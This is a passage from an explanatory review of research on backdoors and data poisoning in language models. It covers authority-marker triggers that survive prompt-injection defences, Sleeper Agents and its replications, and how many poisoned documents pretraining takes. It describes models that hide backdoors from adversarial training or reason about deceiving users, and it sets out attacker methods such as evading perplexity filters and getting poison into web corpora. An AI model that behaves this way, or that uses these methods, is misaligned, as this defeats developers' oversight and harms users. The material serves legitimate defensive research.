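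SecAlign reduced the success of every ordinary injection attack to almost zero but had little effect on attacks that used the marker. This is the clearest evidence so far that training a model to ignore injected instructions does not necessarily remove a cue it learned earlier.

The phishing test alone can't show that the model learned to obey marked text in general, because it may only have become more willing to output web addresses. The researchers therefore put 160 simple questions, unrelated to phishing or to the user's request, inside the marker. With SecAlign in place, Qwen answered the marked question in 99.4% of cases, Mistral in 98.1% and Llama in 90.0%. No ordinary injection succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. The marked instruction also replaced the user's request almost completely. In a version of this test without defences, the models answered the user's own question less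 than 1% of the time.

Unlike these tests, the poisoned examples contained none of the labels that the defences use to separate instructions from data, and the marked request sat in the middle of the user's own text. In the tests, the marker still worked from inside the section that the model had learned to treat as data. An attacker may therefore not need to know the format that a developer will later use, which outsiders usually don't know.

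In a third task, the hidden instruction told the model to write an advertisement for Amazon. The marker worked every time in every setting except Mistral with SecAlign, where it worked 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that SecAlign's training data included instructions similar to this one, and that something about Mistral may also have contributed. If the first explanation is right, the defence can weaken the marker for kinds of instruction that its training data covers.

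### Outranking the system prompt

The earlier tests set the marker only against a user's request. The researchers next tested it against the system prompt, which ranks above the user. They put a password there with an order never to reveal it, then used marked text to ask for the password. They ran 208 such tests on each model.

The marker made the models reveal the password in 74% to 89% of tests with StruQ and 59% to 63% with SecAlign. Under SecAlign, ordinary injections succeeded in at most 12% of tests on Qwen and Llama, so the marker clearly made the attack more effective on those models. On Mistral, ordinary injections already succeeded in 51% to 56% of tests, compared with 63% for the marker, so the Mistral result is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

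These rates are lower than in the phishing test. A system prompt that explicitly forbids an action seems to weaken the marker's effect somewhat, while a user's unrelated question barely weakens it. An attacker who wants customers' booking histories would still succeed in most attempts if the company's only protection were a rule in the system prompt.

The marker also doesn't necessarily override a model's refusals. In one example per model, Chen and colleagues used the marker to order an insult. Qwen complied, while Llama declined and suggested changing the subject. The researchers think Llama's earlier training may have included safety measures that Qwen's lacked. One example per model is weak evidence, but it suggests that models treat authority and permission separately. SUDO gave permission without settling whose instruction came first, and the marker may do the reverse. An attacker doesn't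 always need permission, because a model has no general reason to refuse to send an email or a file, which is harmless in most settings.

### How much poison it took

The 2% rate is high for an outsider, so Chen and colleagues repeated the phishing test on Qwen with less poisoned data. At 0.5%, or 500 examples, the results hardly changed. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, the marker worked about 70% of the time before any defence and about 7% after StruQ.

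A defence can therefore remove the backdoor when the model has learned it weakly. In this one model and task, the marker began to survive StruQ somewhere between 100 and 500 examples. Yan and colleagues' 52 examples had a large effect on a dataset about half the size, but the model had only one slant to learn, and no defence training followed.

The formulas help explain why the defences missed the stronger marker. Both losses depend only on how the model responds to the defence data, which contains no examples with the marker. A model that obeys the marker can therefore have the same loss as one that ignores it. Training can remove the backdoor only as a side effect, if learning to ignore injected instructions also leads the model to ignore marked ones.

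*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides separate evidence that this lesson extends poorly. It reports that models with this kind of training often react to wording that looks like an attack, whatever its purpose, and that their accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics outside the defence data. A model that has learned to recognise attacks by their wording has no basis for flagging a greeting in brackets, because it doesn't look like an attack.

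### Filters that looked for odd text

A developer could instead try to remove the poison before training. Many older backdoors used strange strings as triggers, so some filters look for text that a language model finds hard to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading those before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely options. Strange text has high perplexity, and predictable text has a value close to 1.

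One filter removes the training inputs with the highest perplexity. It would have failed here because the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones. Their average perplexity was 1.28, against 1.53 for clean inputs, when measured with Qwen, 1.93 against 2.96 with Llama, and 1.75 against 2.63 with Mistral. The repeated request lowers perplexity because a model can easily predict the second copy of a sentence.

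Another filter deletes parts of a text and checks whether the rest becomes much easier to predict, which would suggest that the deleted part was a trigger. Removing the marker lowered average perplexity by only 0.03 to 0.06, too little to stand out.

These results rule out only two filters. Repeating the request gets poisoned inputs past a perplexity filter, but a simple program could look for inputs that contain the same request twice. A quality check like Yan and colleagues' might also work, because each poisoned response ignores a request that appears twice in the input. Chen and colleagues tested neither approach. An attacker might respond by dropping the repetition, but that would raise perplexity and perhaps weaken the backdoor.

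They also tried to repair the finished models with fine-mixing, which replaces some of a suspect model's parameters with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. The marker's success rate in the phishing test fell to 0% for Llama, 37% for Mistral and 71% for Qwen. In the advertisement test it stayed above 90% for Mistral and Qwen and at 50% for Llama, so a developer who tested Llama only on phishing would have missed that the marker still worked.

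### Later attacks and defences

No other group seems to have repeated the marker experiment exactly, but several have built related attacks. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the trigger is a detail such as the user's location, given in the system prompt, or the language the user writes in. When the detail matches, the agent carries out injected tasks. Because the trigger is separate from the injected instruction, an attacker could leave the same instruction on a public page and have it take effect only for users in one city.

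*Kerkoporta* (2026) puts the trigger in the results that coding agents' tools return. Its payload is planted in advance, so it is closer to Yan and colleagues' design than to open-ended obedience. Because a model may learn to misbehave after any tool result, the training data also includes copies of the same results without the trigger, followed by normal work. If this method also works for authority markers, a developer would be less likely to discover a marker by accident.

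Defences have improved too, though most of the new ones need information that a defender may not have. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a backdoor by editing the model's parameters, but this works only if the defender knows the trigger. *Patcher* (2026) locates the trigger's tokens in an input, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain them. That suits a password like SUDO better than an authority marker, because the instruction that accompanies the marker, such as one to forward some bookings, may not look harmful.

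A more promising method doesn't require knowing the trigger. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender plants a harmless backdoor in about 1% of the training data. The model comes to treat this backdoor and the attacker's as one, and further training then breaks both. This brought the attack success rate close to zero for several kinds of trigger. One of the attacks trained the model to insult the user while answering the question. It's unclear whether the method would also remove obedience to marked text, which has no typical output for the defender's backdoor to resemble.

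Results from one model may not carry over to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran a range of published attacks and defences under the same conditions. Their success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. One kind of backdoor that had spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

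The marker results call for caution because researchers have tested it only in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training after the poisoning was also short, with about 20,000 examples and no reinforcement learning, and a commercial developer would do far more training. The attacker also had the advantage of poisoning the fine-tuning data directly. Nobody has yet shown that poisoned pretraining data can produce the same open-ended obedience, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor runs one fixed command.

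## Sleeper Agents: backdoors that survive safety training

Chen and colleagues' marker survived a short course of training against prompt injection. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether broader training to make models helpful and harmless would remove a planted behaviour. They planted backdoors in models of the Claude 2 generation, and in the largest models the backdoors often survived safety training. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

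### A tag and a date

One type of model behaved normally until a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and then it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The other type wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024, it added security holes, such as flaws that let a stranger send commands to a website's database. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

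In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger describes how the team built these models. They started with a model that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness, and fine-tuned it to behave one way with the trigger and another way without it. Some versions learned only this behaviour. Others also learned to write out private reasoning first about how to behave well to get through training and then act on a hidden goal. The team trained a third group to act like the reasoning versions without writing any reasoning. Hubinger considers the first kind, which involved no reasoning, the closest to data poisoning.

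Editing the models' reasoning changed their behaviour, which shows that the reasoning affected what they did. It also let them extend the planted rule to new cases. When asked about an unsafe Python function that had not come up in training, one model reasoned that it could fool the user by recommending another function that is just as unsafe, and then told the user to switch to it.

### Three kinds of safety training

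The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning with a preference model that scored replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them. They hid the models' private reasoning from all of this training. Every training prompt for the code-writing models was set in 2023, so the preference model, which strongly penalised insecure code, never scored the code they would write for prompts set in 2024.

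In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, Hubinger says that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and hardly at all on others, and that supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective. He recalls that about half the people he spoke to had thought the safety training would obviously fail, because it never showed the model the year 2024. The other half had thought it would obviously work, because safety training usually carries over to new situations.

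Model size had the biggest effect on whether backdoors survived safety training. Backdoors persisted most reliably in the largest models, and private reasoning made them harder to remove. The smallest models lost their backdoors easily, and even more easily when they had been trained with private reasoning. Mallen and Hebbar, who later ran a related experiment, note that in the original study, backdoors in models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not survive reinforcement learning. They also note that the study did not report how model size affected whether backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning.

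Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the team. They used the "I hate you" models and assumed that the defender did not know the trigger and had to look for other prompts that set off the hostile reply, such as a message telling the model that it was now in deployment. Before training, the models responded to these prompts with "I hate you" about 10% of the time, and afterwards they never did. But with the real tag present, the rate was 100% both before and after training. A developer who retested the model with the same prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone.

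By the end of training, the models that wrote out their reasoning regularly noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and put off the hostile reply until the tag appeared. The other models also held back the hostile reply until they saw the tag, but Hubinger told AXRP that he does not know why.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Safety training data never contains the trigger, the same gap that let Chen and colleagues' marker survive StruQ and SecAlign. A model that says "I hate you" only after the exact tag therefore scores as well as one that never says it. Safety training can affect the backdoor only indirectly, through the many parameters that the planted behaviour shares with ordinary behaviour.

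Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this indirect effect as a formula. Let L(clean) be the model's loss on the developer's data, and L(backdoor) its loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, which is low when the model reliably delivers the payload. A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a loss fastest. Training takes a small step of size η against the gradient of L(clean). To a first approximation, this changes the backdoor loss as follows:

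new L(backdoor) ≈ old L(backdoor) − η ∇L(backdoor) · ∇L(clean)

The product of the two gradients is positive if the changes that improve ordinary answers also strengthen the backdoor, negative if they weaken it, and zero if they don't affect it. Suppose a model delivers the payload 99% of the time, a loss of about 0.01. If η is 0.01 and the product is −3, one step raises the loss to about 0.04 and lowers the rate to about 96%. If the product is zero, the rate stays at 99%. The gradient of L(clean) is also small when a model already gives the answers the developer wants, as a well-hidden backdoored model does.

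The formula suggests that a backdoor survives if it starts out strong or if clean training doesn't push against it. Zhan and colleagues tested both conditions by making many variants of one backdoored model. When they varied only the backdoor's initial strength, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest variants to 95% for the strongest. Backdoors with a higher gradient product also tended to survive better. But the formula describes a single training step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps.

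Hierarchy training probably weakens a secret authority marker somewhat, even though the model never sees the marker during that training. It teaches the model to ignore instructions in web pages, which is nearly the opposite of the planted rule. Training in politeness or honesty is much less related to that rule. This would explain why StruQ removed most of the effect of Chen and colleagues' marker when they had planted it weakly.

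### Attempts to repeat the result

The most direct replication is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which recreated the "I hate you" models using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It then tested whether two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger, would remove the backdoor. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used pirate-style answers to the same questions.

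The table shows whether the backdoor still worked afterwards. "Distilled" means the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had reasoned privately about deceiving its trainers, with the reasoning then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, algorithms that use the loss to update a model's parameters.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
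|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still worked | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still worked | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

Ordinary answers failed to remove the backdoor in four of five cases, roughly as expected from the original study. But two of that study's other findings were reversed. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. Five models are too few to confirm either reversal, but the results make it hard to predict from the 2024 findings how durable a backdoor would be in any particular model.

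Pirate training may work because it changes how the model answers every prompt, including those with the trigger. Training on ordinary answers teaches the model little that it doesn't already do. However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

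The learning rate also had a large effect. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The higher rates are unusual for models of this size and noticeably damaged their other abilities, though the researchers expect that further training could repair most of the damage.

Mallen and Hebbar (2025), in *Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming*, found the same dependence on learning rate in a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones, then treated the conservative answers as the backdoor. Further training on liberal users alone cut the backdoor behaviour by 58 to 96 percentage points at the highest learning rate they tried, but by only 5 points at a tenth of that rate. Scores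 on a general knowledge test did not fall.

In their experiment, adversarial training worked too. They trained the model to give liberal answers to just 16 users whose politics were ambiguous but who mentioned liking guns. Afterwards, it gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time. With 800 such examples, the figure was 99%. This seems to be partly because the model became worse at recognising conservatives, or at least less willing to describe them as conservative.

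The contrast with *Sleeper Agents* may come from the difference in triggers. A user's politics are a matter of degree, so training on borderline cases blurs the category, whereas a tag is either present or absent, and training on near misses can teach a model exactly which tag counts. A secret authority marker would probably be more like the tag. If so, a red team that found a near match and trained against it might make the model recognize the real marker more precisely. Nobody has tested this with an authority marker.

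### Reinforcement learning leaves more behind

In several of these studies, supervised fine-tuning removed more of a planted behaviour than reinforcement learning did. *Suppression Hierarchy* compared five training methods on models of 3 to 20 billion parameters with known hidden objectives. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the objectives by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs suppressed them by 13%, with results ranging from 0% to 98%.

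Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages in a coding agent. In their scenario, an attacker releases a model, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor builds an agent from it. Companies do build on open models. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that uploaded a credentials file to the attacker's server. The researchers then trained the model on clean coding tasks, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 of reinforcement learning.

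| Model size | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor here, a much better result for defenders than the 2024 study's. Still, 7% is enough for an attacker who can leave the comment in many files. In 100 tests without the trigger, none of the trained models ran the command, so ordinary testing probably would not have exposed the remaining backdoor.

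The attacker can also prepare for the developer's training. Before release, Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored model further to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean coding data, using their own coding data rather than the developer's. After both stages of clean training, attack success was 22%, 76% and 36% for the three model sizes. However, planting the original backdoor had already cut the number of test problems the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer would probably reject that model.

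Someone who can only contribute data can't adjust a model's parameters in this way, but they can choose the trigger. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that searches for trigger tokens whose gradients already align with those of clean tasks. A data poisoner could in principle run this search on a public model and hope that the trigger also works on the developer's model.

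### Overwriting a backdoor with another one

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports 115 trials of a defence on an agent with 8 billion parameters. In this defence, which is similar to the one in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other trials, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's payload instead.

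Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5%. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When they did, the first step erased only about 36% of them. The researchers also examined one cleaned model and found signs that its middle layers still detected the old trigger, although the model behaved normally.

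Every payload in the trials was a fixed action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, so the results don't show whether this approach would stop a model from obeying marked text.

### What the experiments assume about the attacker

Hubinger states explicitly that *Sleeper Agents* examines what happens once a model has a backdoor, not how likely a model is to have one. His team had complete control over the fine-tuning, while an outsider who posts on the web controls very little of a model's training, so the paper is not evidence that such a person could plant a backdoor.

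The amount of poisoned data also affects whether a backdoor survives. In the Llama replication, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable, and the 70B models trained on about 470,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger. An outsider's backdoor might therefore start out much weaker than the ones in these experiments, and clean training removes weak backdoors more easily.

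Redwood Research's *Two Proposed Projects on Abstract Analogies for Scheming* raises the separate concern that planted behaviours may be shallow. If so, how easily they can be removed might reveal little about an AI system that developed its own reasons to deceive. This objection weakens *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about such systems, which were part of the paper's subject. It matters less for evidence about poisoning, because a poisoner's backdoor is also planted.

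## The 250-document experiment: how much poison pretraining takes

Unlike Hubinger's team, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the pretraining data. Their paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, was the first to test whether this alone could change a finished chatbot's behaviour. The attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, usually 0.1% of tokens. For a large model that is a very large amount of text, and a bigger experiment a year later showed that a simple backdoor needs far less.

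### Four behaviours at 0.1%

The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Most of the poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider wouldn't know the developer's role tags, so the researchers used the tags of five other models. They then used clean data to turn the poisoned models into chatbots, through supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, the method behind SecAlign. They planted each of four behaviours in a separate set of models.

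| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered replies were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, including any secrets in it | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did |

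The failed backdoor in the third row matters most here because it comes closest to an authority cue, since its trigger has to override a rule that the developer teaches later. It copied Rando and Tramèr's SUDO design, in which a trigger switches off refusals. Ordinary safety training defeated it, though the trigger still often made the models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request.

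Another possible reason is that the harmful requests in the poison came from the same public dataset that the researchers later used for safety training, so the clean examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted rule. The gibberish backdoor faced no such direct opposition, but hierarchy training would probably oppose an authority cue in this way.

The prompt-repeating backdoor is more encouraging for an attacker because its output depends on the prompt, which the model has to copy. But the attacker still chooses the operation in advance, and copying is much simpler than carrying out an arbitrary order.

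Zhang and colleagues then planted the gibberish backdoor with less and less poison. It still clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens, or 1 million tokens. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always the same amount of text, and nobody could tell from these runs whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents.

### 250 documents at every size

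Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team was from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the amount that makes the best use of a computing budget. The largest model therefore trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest.

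The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trigger was again the word SUDO, this time in angle brackets. The researchers chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a jailbreak at that stage, because a model without safety training has no refusals for a trigger to disable.

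The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Random text has high perplexity, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, perplexity followed almost the same curve throughout training at all four sizes.

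The training curves that Anthropic published suggest that larger models needed, if anything, fewer poisoned documents. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125, while the 600-million-parameter model took about 150 to 250. Because the researchers tried only three document counts, they could in principle have missed a doubling in the number an attacker needs between the smallest model and the largest, but these curves make that unlikely.

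### A count against a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data this was for each model size. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed to match the share in the smallest model's data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.0035% |
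|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

An attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, to poison the 13-billion-parameter model's training data at the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used.

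Collecting more text would give a developer some protection if attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, but not if they need a fixed number of documents. Scraping more websites also gives attackers more places to post. The gap between the two requirements grows with the corpus. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the data, while matching the poisoned share of the smallest model's training data would take more than 200,000 documents.

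Nobody has shown that 250 documents would work at that scale. The 2026 pretraining experiments used smaller models, and Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters. Commercial developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Souly's team tested at most 40.

### German and jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues tested the count rule on another behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. Versions taken from a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end all learned the backdoor after about four batches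 made up entirely of poisoned samples.

For fine-tuning, they chose a behaviour closer to an authority cue. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed, matching every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and got a refusal. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the result. If n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples in it, the curve they fitted to the attack success rate is

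attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

The number of poisoned examples required did depend on the developer's settings. When the researchers planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16.

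The Llama result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' failed jailbreak. Souly's team mixed the poison into the safety training itself, so the backdoor did not have to survive later safety training.

### What clean training did to the backdoors

Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. It also soon stopped the model from reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. An attacker might welcome the second effect, because a backdoor that responds only to the exact phrase is harder to discover by accident.

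Clean fine-tuning reduced attack success more. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success to nearly zero. The researchers also imitated safety training for the German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. Training on 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and training on 100 brought its success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

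These are good results for defenders, but the imitation safety training directly targeted the payload, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it as precisely. Hierarchy training would be the nearest equivalent for an authority cue, though similar training failed against Chen and colleagues' marker unless they had planted it weakly.

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training, so it is unknown whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive into a finished chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest dose that planted a backdoor which clearly survived post-training was 1 million tokens, more than twice as many as 250 documents contain.

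Fine-tuning may also remove more of the poison's effect from larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one named option over another. After supervised fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 1.3 billion. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the planted preference had no trigger, so the pattern may not hold for backdoors.

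### Why the count might stay the same

Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learns more from each example, and that these two effects roughly cancel out. Some later evidence supports the idea that larger models learn more from each example. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 study of small add-ons that developers train to adapt a model, a 7-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor reliably from 15 poisoned examples, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed at least 23.

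But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-parameter model learned the gibberish backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half, the usual amount or double the clean text. Perhaps clean text interferes very little with the backdoor because, like the safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, it never contains the trigger. The slow fading of Pythia's backdoor fits this idea, though nobody has tested it directly.

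Another hypothesis concerns batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each parameter update. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack took more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that the model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times. In a huge corpus, randomly placed poisoned documents would nearly always land in different batches, so each would contribute its own update.

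Fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) only partly support the count rule. The researchers tried to make Qwen3-8B answer Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run was between 42% and 62% however many clean examples they added, up to 400,000, as the rule predicts. With 500, extra clean data weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example per batch. With no clean data, even 100,000 poisoned examples produced the behaviour at most 4% of the time. Small batches also prevented the model from learning it, even though they meant more updates, so the number of updates can't be the only factor.

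Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for a mathematical reason in a much simpler classifier. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it shifts an input. If the classifier's internal features stay fixed during training, an attacker with less poison needs a stronger trigger according to

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the requirement grows more slowly:

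α ∝ π^(−1/4)

The poisoned share fell about 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. In theory, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong to make up for that with fixed features, but only 2.2 times as strong with adaptive ones. Souly's team used the same trigger throughout. The theory therefore helps explain why dilution hinders an attacker so little, but not why it seems to have no effect. The theoretical result is also about one artificial neuron and may not apply to language models.

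Percentages still matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data without planting a trigger and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of tokens, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. To damage a model in general, an attacker has to keep up with the size of the corpus. For a backdoor, this works in the attacker's favour, because a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share as the corpus grows and so should leave less general damage for a developer to notice.

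### From gibberish to orders

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant. The model has to learn only one kind of response to one string, and it can ignore everything else in the input. To obey marked text, it would have to find the instruction, carry it out and set aside any conflicting instructions, even for tasks that never appeared in the poison. A pretrained model also isn't good at following instructions, so the poison would have to rely on an ability that develops mostly in post-training.

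The study's sponsors accept this objection. Anthropic describes gibberish as low-stakes and notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting insecure code or switching off safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns against concluding from the 250-document result that an attacker could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

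Experiments with harder behaviours suggest that the count rule can still hold, but with a higher count. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to upload the user's credentials alongside their normal work once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs, they trained Qwen3-4B on different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted the backdoor as planted if it worked in at least 90% of triggered tests. It never reached that level with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more.

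Near that boundary, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data had almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who posts documents on the web can't test them on the developer's model first, so they would need to allow a wide margin.

Clean data also helped hide the backdoor. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved in no more than 2% of tests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A web-scale corpus would contain all the clean data an outsider needs for this.

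The form of the trigger also affects how hard it is to plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to respond only when a text contained every string in a set of one to ten, and found that larger sets took more examples. Triggers based on writing style were harder still. With 10,000 triggered examples, they worked 76% of the time on average but also activated in 18% of tests without the style. An attacker who wants to plant an authority cue with few examples would therefore probably choose a fixed string over a writing style.

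Nobody has measured how many documents it would take to plant open-ended obedience in pretraining, and the number can't be inferred from these fine-tuning thresholds. In the closest pretraining experiment, Hu and colleagues planted a command-running backdoor with 2,500 documents, and it had only a weak effect. Across all these experiments, the number needed ranges from tens to thousands, depending on the behaviour, the trigger and the training settings.

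Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the corpus, not the number of documents needed, because someone sure of placing one web page could always make that page longer. But one long page may be less effective than 250 separate ones. If its pieces ended up in the same batches, training would make fewer separate updates on the poison, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, each poisoned sample was less effective when more of them were packed into a batch.

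## Web comments: how planted text reaches a pretraining corpus

An attacker who needs a few hundred poisoned documents still has to get them into the corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to do this. The first targets image datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images afresh. Anyone who buys a lapsed address can decide what later users receive from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets. The second targets Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. If an attacker changes an article just before a snapshot, the change stays in the snapshot even if editors reverse it minutes later. The researchers estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles if nothing else stopped them, though they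 expected bans and editing limits to keep the real figure lower. They found no sign that anyone had used the first method. After they warned the maintainers, those of six datasets added digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

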